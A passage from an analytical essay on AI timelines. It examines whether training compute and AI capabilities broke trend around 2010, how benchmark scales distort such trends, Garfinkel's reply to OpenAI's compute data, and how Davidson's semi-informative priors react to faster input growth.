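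The capability records around 2010 give some support for concentration, since the clearest breaks came in fields that had adopted large neural networks. Douglas and Verstyuk also find that their model would fit machine-learning benchmarks better, though not counts of published papers, if total computing power had grown as fast as the compute of milestone systems. Unlike a sudden fall in returns, concentration doesn't require a coincidence, and it explains differences between fields that a fall in returns alone would not.

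### Capability has no natural unit

So far S has been a quantity with a fixed unit, like length or temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has one. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but not 50% better. Benchmark scores can likewise rank models without showing how far apart they are. In the ECI, the assumed S-shaped curve sets the size of each gap between models, and other curves would fit the data about as well.

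Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all of AI's earlier progress, but on a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis considers the logarithmic scale more natural because the time a person needs also rises steeply with the difficulty of a task, though the data don't require it.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that task difficulty doesn't rise steadily even with the logarithm of human completion time. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this range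 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in the years when the trend seemed to steepen. The small rise in difficulty over this range can't explain the rapid growth above 30 minutes.

Uneven units are a bigger problem for gradual changes than for sudden ones. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into an accelerating curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. In a noisy yearly series, however, a curve and a corner are hard to tell apart.

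Joining two tests can also distort a capability trend. If the newer test separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress could seem to speed up at the join. Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply, and in the ECI data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no join, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern could appear if capabilities really had accelerated. Joining tests could also make a real break look smaller, if the newer ones separated models less sharply.

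### Tests that start late and fill up early

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and progress looks slower as models approach it. At the returns Mertens and colleagues found, a year of compute growth would raise a score of 50% by 3.4 points at the old rate and by 12.2 points at the new one. From 95%, the gains would be 0.6 and 1.9 points. The gain at the new rate is still more than three times as large, but mislabelled questions and chance variation could easily hide a difference of just over one point. Converting the scores to log-odds restores an even scale in principle, but it also magnifies those small errors near the top.

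A benchmark can also start too late to show a change in the pace of progress. Researchers rarely spend money on a test that every system fails, so a benchmark's history tends to begin when systems are starting to succeed. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, the year of the break in compute, so it has no record of slower years before it. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, and they can add new tests as they appear. They set its starting value in 2009 and had only 14 yearly observations to compare with their model. Almost none of the index comes from before 2010, so it cannot show whether progress sped up that year.

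### What a test for a break could have found

A shortage of early data also weakens statistical tests. Suppose an analyst fits separate lines before and after the break, and the noise around them has standard deviation σ, in OOMs of compute. The standard error of each slope is σ/√Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the year of each point and t̄ is the average year. The sum is 82.5 for ten yearly points but only 2 for three, because three points span so little time.

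With ten points on each side of the break, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of σ√(1/82.5 + 1/82.5), or 0.156σ. The true difference of 0.46 is therefore about 3/σ standard errors. With three points before the break and ten after, the standard error rises to 0.716σ, and the same difference is only about 0.64/σ standard errors.

The chess and Go regressions give realistic values for σ. Individual chess programs scattered around the regression line by 180 Elo points, and each tenfold increase added 242 points, so σ is 0.75 OOMs. The same calculation for Go, 396 divided by 246, gives 1.6 OOMs. The last column below shows the chance that the usual 5% significance test would detect a break of this size.

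| Noise | Yearly points before and after | Break in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in chess (0.75 OOMs) | 10 and 10 | 4.0 | 98% |
| As in chess (0.75 OOMs) | 3 and 10 | 0.9 | 14% |
| As in Go (1.6 OOMs) | 10 and 10 | 1.8 | 45% |
| As in Go (1.6 OOMs) | 3 and 10 | 0.4 | 7% |

Even with no break, the test would find one 5% of the time, so a 7% chance of detection is barely better than guessing. A series of yearly records might be less noisy than individual programs, which would make a break easier to detect. But the calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the date of the break and the amount of noise, and that each year's error is independent of the last. In practice, analysts have to estimate the date and the noise, and capability series tend to stay above or below trend for several years at a time, which makes detection harder.

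Suppose a forecaster gives a break of this size a 50% chance, and then a test on a chess-like series detects no break. With ten years of data on each side, her probability should fall to about 2%. With only three years before the break, it should fall only to 48%. Chess has a long record, but it had no surge in inputs, since spending on chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. Inputs to image recognition did surge, but its record is too short. Most other capability records around 2010 are short or change tests partway through, so failing to detect a break in them is weak evidence that none occurred.

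## Does faster growth in inputs by itself make early AGI more likely?

In 2018, OpenAI presented its compute data as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. It named three drivers of AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) and concentrated on compute, the easiest to measure. In many existing fields, more compute seemed to improve performance predictably. Developers also had room to spend more, since the largest training runs used hardware costing less than ten million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI admitted that past trends can't show how long growth will last, and that huge amounts of compute sometimes just expose the shortcomings of current algorithms.

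In *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, Brockman (2018) credited OpenAI's recent results in robotics, language and the video game Dota 2 to simple ideas and large amounts of computation. Brockman also told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend in AI compute to continue for another five years on existing hardware, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

The optimistic reading assumes that compute drives capability and that people keep their old estimate of what each unit of compute achieves. Under those assumptions, if compute has been growing faster than people realised, capability should soon be further along than they expected.

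### Garfinkel's reply

Garfinkel argued that the new data on compute shouldn't make people expect AGI sooner. By 2018 people already knew roughly what AI systems could do, so the data only showed that those results had taken more compute than people had thought.

He added that people had also overestimated how long the growth could last, since the faster spending rises, the sooner the money runs out. (Carey put the limit at 3.5 to ten years.) If compute was one of the main drivers of progress, progress would slow fairly soon, barring major changes, and people would be disappointed by how far AI had come by then.

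He called this "something like the default" interpretation, because people in other fields usually treat rapidly rising research inputs as bad news. Anyone who treats AI differently should have clear reasons. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the computing power a typical talented researcher can use, the trend implies little about future progress.

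### The exception: a compute threshold

Garfinkel allows one way for the compute data to bring AGI closer. Suppose AGI becomes possible once developers have some minimum amount of compute. The argument then needs three premises:

- Someone can estimate that minimum from evidence unrelated to current returns on compute, such as the computing power of the human brain.
- Developers will reach it before growth in compute hits its limits.
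- Having that much compute would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large share of what people can do.

If all three hold, faster growth might mean reaching the threshold in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel thinks it is very difficult to make a convincing case for all three. The growth data would mostly change the expected date for people who already accept the argument, and would give others little reason to accept it.

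Carey supplied numbers for such an argument by estimating the compute needed for three milestones. The first is simulating a human brain for the eighteen years of a childhood. The second is simulating one for 300 years, roughly how long a person would need to play the 2.5 million games of Go that AlphaGo Zero took to become superhuman. The third is the evolution of nervous systems over a billion years. The table converts his estimates to FLOP and gives the time to reach each milestone from AlphaGo Zero, which he put at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

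| Milestone | FLOP | Years at 0.17 OOMs a year | Years at 0.63 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain for 18 years, lowest estimate | 2 × 10²² | Already passed | Already passed |
| Brain for 18 years, median estimate | 6 × 10²⁶ | 21 | 5.6 |
| Brain for 300 years, median estimate | 9 × 10²⁷ | 28 | 7.5 |
| Brain for 18 years, highest estimate | 6 × 10³³ | 62 | 17 |
| Evolution of nervous systems, lowest estimate | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 108 | 29 |

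The estimates for a single childhood span more than eleven orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers disagree about how much detail a simulation needs. This uncertainty is a serious problem for the first premise, but faster growth makes it matter less. Developers would cross the whole range in about 18 years at the new rate, rather than 68 at the old one.

The third premise is also questionable, because Carey's childhood comparison assumes that the AI system has a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. The largest training runs have probably reached his median childhood figure. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the five largest models now use about 10,000 times as much compute as the five largest did then. Today's largest models are far more capable than AlphaGo Zero, but AGI has not arrived.

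Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the best-known forecast of this kind. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she estimated how much compute AGI would take and how quickly developers were gaining access to more, then got the date by simple division. The essay judges her premises "impressively correct" and her conclusion twenty years too late. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, whereas the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute AGI requires was the hard part, and that she got it seriously wrong.

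"Twenty years too late" compares one forecast with newer forecasts, so it could still prove unfair. If it is right, the best-known threshold forecast put AGI too late, even though it assumed that compute would keep growing quickly.

### How well did anyone know what AI could do?

People who forecast from the absolute amount of compute had a reply to Garfinkel, which appeared in a 2019 online exchange. In their simple model, capability is compute multiplied by the effectiveness of the algorithms, and human-level AI arrives when capability reaches a certain level. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or capability is higher than they thought. Garfinkel's conclusion requires the algorithms to be worse, so it depends on people having measured capability accurately.

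The participants disagreed about what to conclude from comparing AlphaZero to a blackbird. By a count of neurons, the two had roughly the same computing power. By that measure, AI in 2018 should have looked unimpressive beside people, and further growth in computing power could bring much larger advances. A critic found blackbirds far more impressive than AlphaZero, because they cope with the physical world instead of a board with a few legal moves, and they don't get millions of practice rounds. If AlphaZero achieved so much less with the same computing power, the critic argued, its algorithms needed a lot of work.

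A second critic asked whether the threshold forecaster would agree with Garfinkel if everyone knew what score on some test corresponded to human-level AI. The forecaster said yes, as long as people had already known roughly how capable AI was and how fast it was improving. The critic, who trusted extrapolations of progress more, thought that anyone who had extrapolated without knowing about the growth in compute should lengthen their timelines.

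Simple algebra combines the two positions. Let s = c + a, where s, c and a are the logarithms of capability, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a forecaster learns that compute grew by 0.63 OOMs a year over a decade rather than the 0.17 she had thought, a difference of 4.6 OOMs in total. She must lower her estimate of a, raise her estimate of s, or do both. If her errors about a and s are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σₐ and σₛ, she should lower her estimate of a by a share σₐ²/(σₐ² + σₛ²) of the difference and raise her estimate of s by the rest.

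With σₐ = 2 OOMs and σₛ = 1, she lowers her estimate for algorithms by 3.7 OOMs and raises her estimate of capability by 0.9. If she had measured capability perfectly, she would lower her estimate for algorithms by the full 4.6, as Garfinkel's argument requires. Nobody in 2018 had measured capability that well. Error rates for images and speech were precise, but they didn't show how far AI was from AGI.

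### The same growth rates in two models

Suppose a forecaster knows how much compute the largest systems use today, and learns that it has been growing by 0.63 OOMs a year rather than the 0.17 she had assumed. How this changes her forecast date for AGI depends on what she thinks is left to do.

In a threshold model, AGI needs a fixed amount of further compute, say 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). That takes 35 years at the old rate of 0.17 OOMs a year and 9.5 years at the new rate of 0.63. In a distance model, AGI is a fixed number of units of capability away, say 20, and the forecaster has watched AI advance by one unit a year. Learning that compute grew faster than she thought doesn't change the pace she observed, so her forecast stays at 20 years as long as compute keeps growing at 0.63 OOMs a year. It does lower her estimate of how much capability each OOM adds, from 5.9 units to 1.6.

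That matters once growth slows. After ten years, ten units remain. If growth then falls back to 0.17 OOMs a year, progress drops to 0.27 units a year, and those ten units take another 37 years.

| What remains | Before the news | Growth stays at 0.63 | Growth falls to 0.17 after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs of compute | 35 years | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 8 OOMs of compute | 47 years | 12.7 years | 20 years |
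| 20 units of capability | 20 years | 20 years | 47 years |

In the threshold model, a temporary surge in inputs still brings AGI much closer, because developers keep the gains they have made. In the distance model, the same news can only leave the date unchanged or push it back. Carey used both kinds of reasoning in one post. Besides his brain milestones, he asked whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. He wrote that anyone who thought the remaining gap was larger should expect AGI to be more than six years away.

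Most forecasters should give both models some weight. Suppose, for example, that the threshold model puts the threshold anywhere from 0 to 20 OOMs away with equal probability, the distance model does the same for a distance of 0 to 60 units, and fast growth will last ten more years. The chance of AGI within fifteen years then rises from 13% to 36% in the threshold model and falls from 25% to 19% in the distance model. A forecaster's overall probability rises if she gives the threshold model more than about 21% weight.

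These ranges are invented, and the result is sensitive to how long the faster growth lasts. If growth fell back immediately, the threshold model's estimate would stay at 13% and the distance model's would drop to 7%. The news would then lower the overall probability of early AGI unless we were certain of the threshold model.

It also matters whether people learn that compute is growing faster before or after they see the results. Garfinkel's argument concerns past growth whose results were already known. Suppose instead that compute had really been growing at 0.17 OOMs a year, producing one unit of progress a year, and developers then began to increase it by 0.63 OOMs a year. If returns hold, progress rises to 3.7 units a year and the 20 units take 5.4 years. An observer in 2010 who knew that compute was about to grow faster would have had good reason to expect faster progress. By 2018, people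 had seen several years of results from the extra compute, and most of that reason was gone.

### What happened in other fields

Garfinkel based his default on drug discovery and on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They measured research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. They usually calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, but for heart disease the table uses their count of published clinical trials.

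| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Progress | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Steady, about 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Growth fell by more than half | 52-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Little trend in yearly approvals | 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | No large trend in years of life saved | 25-fold |
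| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Productivity growth fell by almost half | 41-fold |

Research productivity rose for only one crop, cotton, and only on a broad measure that includes crop protection research. For new drugs, research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered.

Drug discovery looks worse when measured by spending. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold in the decades to 2010. The industry calls this decline Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Meanwhile, some of the tools that drug companies rely on, such as DNA sequencing, improved as fast as computer chips or faster. This closely parallels the pessimistic reading of AI, since cheaper and more powerful inputs did not lead to more drugs for the money.

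These histories support Garfinkel's claim that rising inputs often go with falling returns. But none of these fields went through a surge like the one in AI. Effort in chip research grew by about 7% a year, whereas training compute has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. We can learn from the histories that steady progress can require growing effort, but not what happens when growth in effort suddenly triples.

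In a model that Bloom and colleagues discuss, the level of technology A grows at the rate αA⁻ᵝS, where S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the long run, technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of effort divided by β. They estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy, so raising annual growth in effort by 1 percentage point eventually adds about 5 points to annual growth in chip density and 0.3 points to growth in economic productivity.

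So even when ideas are getting harder to find, faster growth in effort speeds up progress proportionally. Garfinkel's inference also works in this model. Someone who knows how fast technology advanced, and then discovers that effort grew faster than she thought, has to raise her estimate of β. She should then expect progress to slow if growth in effort slows.

The model also implies a delay. Suppose growth in chip research had jumped from 7% to 26% a year, a 3.7-fold rise like that in training compute. The growth rate of chip density would change little at first, because few extra researchers would have joined yet. By this formula, that rate would double after about four and a half years and reach nine-tenths of its new long-run value after twelve. If compute speeds up AI progress partly by letting researchers run more experiments, capabilities could accelerate gradually after a sharp break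 in inputs.

### Surges that paid off

Computer chips can also support the optimistic view. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that exponential growth is the natural standard for judging a field. It counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times, with roughly 25 times as many researchers. Judged by that total gain, the extra effort was an enormous success. Bloom and colleagues found that chips have the weakest diminishing returns of any case for which they could estimate β. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast, and they think people kept funding that effort because better chips were useful almost everywhere.

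Carey cites two government crash programmes to estimate what a government might spend on one AI experiment. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over three years, nearly 1% of the American economy in 1945, and produced a working bomb that year. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5% of the economy in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing.

These programmes had specific goals, and scientists understood the basic physics before the money arrived. This makes them closer to the threshold model than to an open-ended search for ideas. People also remember them because they worked. The number of clinical trials on cancer grew 14-fold between 1975 and 2006 without a comparable success, and the years of life saved per trial fell by a factor of almost five.

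Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, before the long decline began. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields new ideas may get easier to find at first and harder only later. AI could be in that early phase, and the rise in returns to compute in 2024 is some evidence for it. A forecaster in 2018 would have had trouble recognising that phase.

### How the two readings have fared

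Garfinkel's warning about sustainability came true almost at once, and compute growth did not continue at the old pace for the five more years Brockman had suggested. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute of the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

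However, growth didn't fall all the way back to its pre-2010 rate. In the distance model, slowing from the 11 times a year that OpenAI found to the 4 to 5 times that Epoch AI found would cut the pace of progress by about 40%. No general measure of capability runs through 2018, so nobody can check whether progress slowed then. The measures that begin in 2023 show progress speeding up in 2024.

Most forecasts made since then have predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of results, including his own predictions for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

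| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
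| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last prediction is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it.

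Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and so was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards AGI. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) makes the optimists look less accurate. Of five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses include claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. This record is also compatible with Todd's finding that developments company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

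### Why the outcome doesn't settle the argument

As of late 2026, people who expected rapid progress because of OpenAI's data look closer to the truth than people who expected a disappointing slowdown. This is modest evidence for the optimistic reading. Suppose optimists in 2018 would have given progress this fast a 40% chance and pessimists 20%. The outcome then favours the optimists by 2 to 1, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in the optimistic reading from 50% to 67%.

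Even that may be too generous, because much of the recent progress came from reasoning models, which nobody could have spotted in the compute data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers pausing the scale-up of pretraining while reasoning offered similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. They also spent heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods. If those advances were about as likely on either reading, they are weak evidence about which inference was sound. An optimist could answer that the advances depended on large pretrained models, so investing in compute helped developers find them.

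Garfinkel's forecast of a slowdown was also conditional on there being no major changes. He accepted that there might be good reasons to be more optimistic about AI than about other fields, but denied that the growth data alone provided them. In 2018, a well-supported threshold argument would have given a forecaster such a reason, but simply extending the compute chart would not have, even if it led to the same prediction.

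The forecasts Todd scored test a different question. By 2025, forecasters had years of data on compute growth, so a surprise about its growth rate can't explain their errors. Todd says he and others were unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of his predictions fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had underestimated returns to compute, whereas Garfinkel thought people in 2018 had been overestimating them. Both could be right, since returns changed in between.

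## How do formal outside-view priors respond to a change in input growth?

The forecaster in Davidson's thought experiment, isolated since 1956, learns how fast inputs to AI research have grown and that nobody has built AGI. His 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expresses her situation as a formula, so we can vary the growth of inputs and see how much her probability of AGI changes. The figures below are the probabilities she might have given, at the start of 2021, for AGI by the end of 2036. They illustrate the method and are not current forecasts.

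### Laplace's rule

The formula generalises a rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. The observed success rate is 100%, which is far too confident a forecast after three sunrises. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the success rate after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

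For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. Counting from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success is then 1/66 in the next year and 20% within sixteen years.

Davidson considers this much too high, because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

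### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's reasoning but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or takes for granted:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance of success on the first attempt, written here as 1/X. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** the number of successes in the imaginary record. More of them make the forecaster slower to change her mind after failures.
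- **Regime start-time:** the date from which failures count.
- **Trial definition:** the amount of time or input that counts as one attempt.

With one virtual success, the forecaster starts as if she had seen one success in X imaginary trials. Each real failure adds one trial to the record, so after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(X + n). The chance that it fails is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m trials cancels nearly every term and leaves (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

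P = m/(X + n + m − 1).

With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to come, the probability of AGI within those 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule uses a first-trial probability of 1/2, which gives 16/81, or 20%.

The first-trial probability matters most, and it is the hardest input to estimate. Davidson takes it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests, per year | How informative he finds it |
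|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

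The second class checks the method. If every field's central goal had a high chance of success each year, we should expect more transformative technologies per decade than seems plausible. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The central value of 1/300 gives a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years of starting. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusion.

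The number of virtual successes, v, matters much less. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). For example, after 100 failures, a probability that started at 1/100 falls to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, 1/200 if v is 1, and 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson finds the change too large when v is 0.1 and too small when v is 10, and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. At his central first-trial probability, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the result from 4.2% to 3.6%.

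### Starting the count in 2010

A forecaster who thinks AI entered a new regime around 2010 could move the start-time to that year and count 10 failures instead of 64. The last two columns below show the formula's results for that choice and for the extreme case in which she ignores every failure up to 2020.

| First-trial probability | Count from 1956 | Count from 2000 | Count from 2010 | Ignore all failures |
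|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11.9% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

At the central value, a new regime in 2010 raises the probability of AGI by only 0.7 percentage points. For someone who expected AGI to take centuries, 64 years of failure lowered the probability only slightly, so disregarding those years raises it only slightly. The new start-time matters more for someone who was optimistic at the beginning, because the failures had lowered her probability further.

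Davidson uses 2000 as his late start-time because that is roughly when about a billion dollars could first buy a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain. He also tries very early start-times, since people have arguably always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC cuts the central result to 0.22%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so he gives those years less weight, based on population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the result is about 3%.

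To reach 10% with a 2010 start, the forecaster would need a first-trial probability of about 1/135, more than twice the central value. She could defend that if she thought deep learning could reach AGI where earlier methods would have stalled, but the framework excludes the results that might support this view.

### Counting researchers instead of years

The other way to represent a change in inputs is to change what counts as a trial. Calendar years pass at the same rate however much developers invest, so Davidson also defines trials by research effort and by compute. The research version rests on an equation from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

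dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ determines how past progress affects research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' model in the previous section has the same form, with φ equal to 1 − β.

Davidson assumes that φ is below 1. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. If φ had been 1 or more, technology should have advanced faster and faster. Solving the equation with φ below 1 gives A = kR^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is a constant. Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5.

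Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% rise in total researcher-years then has a constant chance of producing AGI too, so it can serve as a trial. Defining a trial as a fixed amount of research would be simpler, but if research grew exponentially, this would put almost all the probability of AGI into a period of about twenty years. Davidson thinks nobody knows enough to be that specific.

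To set the first-trial probability for this version, he assumes that his calendar-year estimate describes a field whose total research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. His preferred estimate for AI research is about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers, though other sources range from 3% to 21%. At 11%, each year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many 1% rises as a typical year, so it counts as about 2.5 typical years. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year result.

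Doubling the speed of research doesn't quite double the probability, because faster growth also adds to the past failures.

### Counting compute

For compute, Davidson replaces researchers with the growth of C, the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train one system:

dA/dt = δ(dC/dt)A^φ

With the same two assumptions, each 1% rise in C is a trial. Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.48 times a year, which amounts to ln 1.48/ln 1.01, or 39, trials a year. Afterwards it grew about 4.3 times a year, or 147 trials. Under this definition, developers had nearly four times as many attempts at AGI each year after the break.

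Davidson wanted to count all the compute used in AI research, but used the largest runs because total compute is harder to measure. This matters for the 2010 break because total compute probably grew more slowly than the largest runs did. If so, 147 trials a year is too many.

He also has to decide how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research effort as equivalent to about five doublings of the compute used in the largest training run.

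These assumptions determine the first-trial probability. At 4.3% a year, research effort doubles in about 16.5 years, so one doubling of compute counts as 3.3 ordinary years. The 300 ordinary years implied by the central estimate become 91 doublings, or about 6,300 rises of 1%. Davidson starts from the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956 and ends in 2020 with GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Over that period, the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude. Together, the higher spending and lower price give about 4,100 failed trials.

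The table uses these figures to show how the break affects the result. It applies the growth rates for ordinary milestone systems to the largest runs, so it is only a rough illustration.

| Growth in compute | Failed trials by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break in 2010 | 3,000 | 630 | 6.3% |
| Break in 2010, then back to the old rate from 2020 | 4,100 | 630 | 5.7% |
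| Break in 2010, fast growth until 2036 | 4,100 | 2,350 | 18.4% |

A surge that has ended makes AGI slightly less likely in the years ahead, because the extra trials between 2010 and 2020, about 1,100 of them, all failed. Nearly all the effect of the break comes from the additional trials expected in the future, so this version of the prior responds mainly to how long the surge is expected to last.

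The scenario in the last row isn't feasible, because sixteen more years of growth at 0.63 OOMs a year would multiply the compute of the largest run by ten billion. Davidson expects the price of computation to fall only a hundredfold by 2036, and at that price the run would cost about $550 trillion.

### The spending assumptions

Davidson's own forecasts use two levels of spending on the largest run in 2036, a cautious $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. His main method gives a 7% chance of AGI in the first case and 13% in the second. The thousandfold increase in spending less than doubles the probability because it adds only three orders of magnitude to a scale that already runs to about 45 before 2036.

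Because that method relies on an uncertain comparison between compute and research, he adds three others based on biology. One gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, his rough figure for a human brain's computation over thirty years. Another puts even odds at 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate for the whole evolution of nervous systems. It starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain for about two weeks, because he assumes developers would need at least that much to test an AGI. The third spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between those two levels.

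| How he sets the probability | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of compute relative to research | 7% | 13% |
| Human lifetime | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 15% | 28% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

He gives the two spending cases equal weight to get his central estimate of 15% for compute trials. The even spread is a form of the threshold model from the previous section. After GPT-3, each further order of magnitude of compute has about a 4.5% chance of containing the threshold.

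The cautious spending case now looks far too low. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in 2023. If the cost of the largest runs has since grown 2.4 times a year, it is now about $1 billion. At Epoch AI's current rate of 3.5 times a year, it would be about $4 billion. These are extrapolations, and some important models, such as GPT-5, fall well below the trend. But even the lower figure is ten times the amount Davidson allowed for 2036.

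The cautious case implies a training run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036. Today's largest models have probably reached that level, partly because developers spent much more than he assumed. The aggressive case is still about a thousand times larger.

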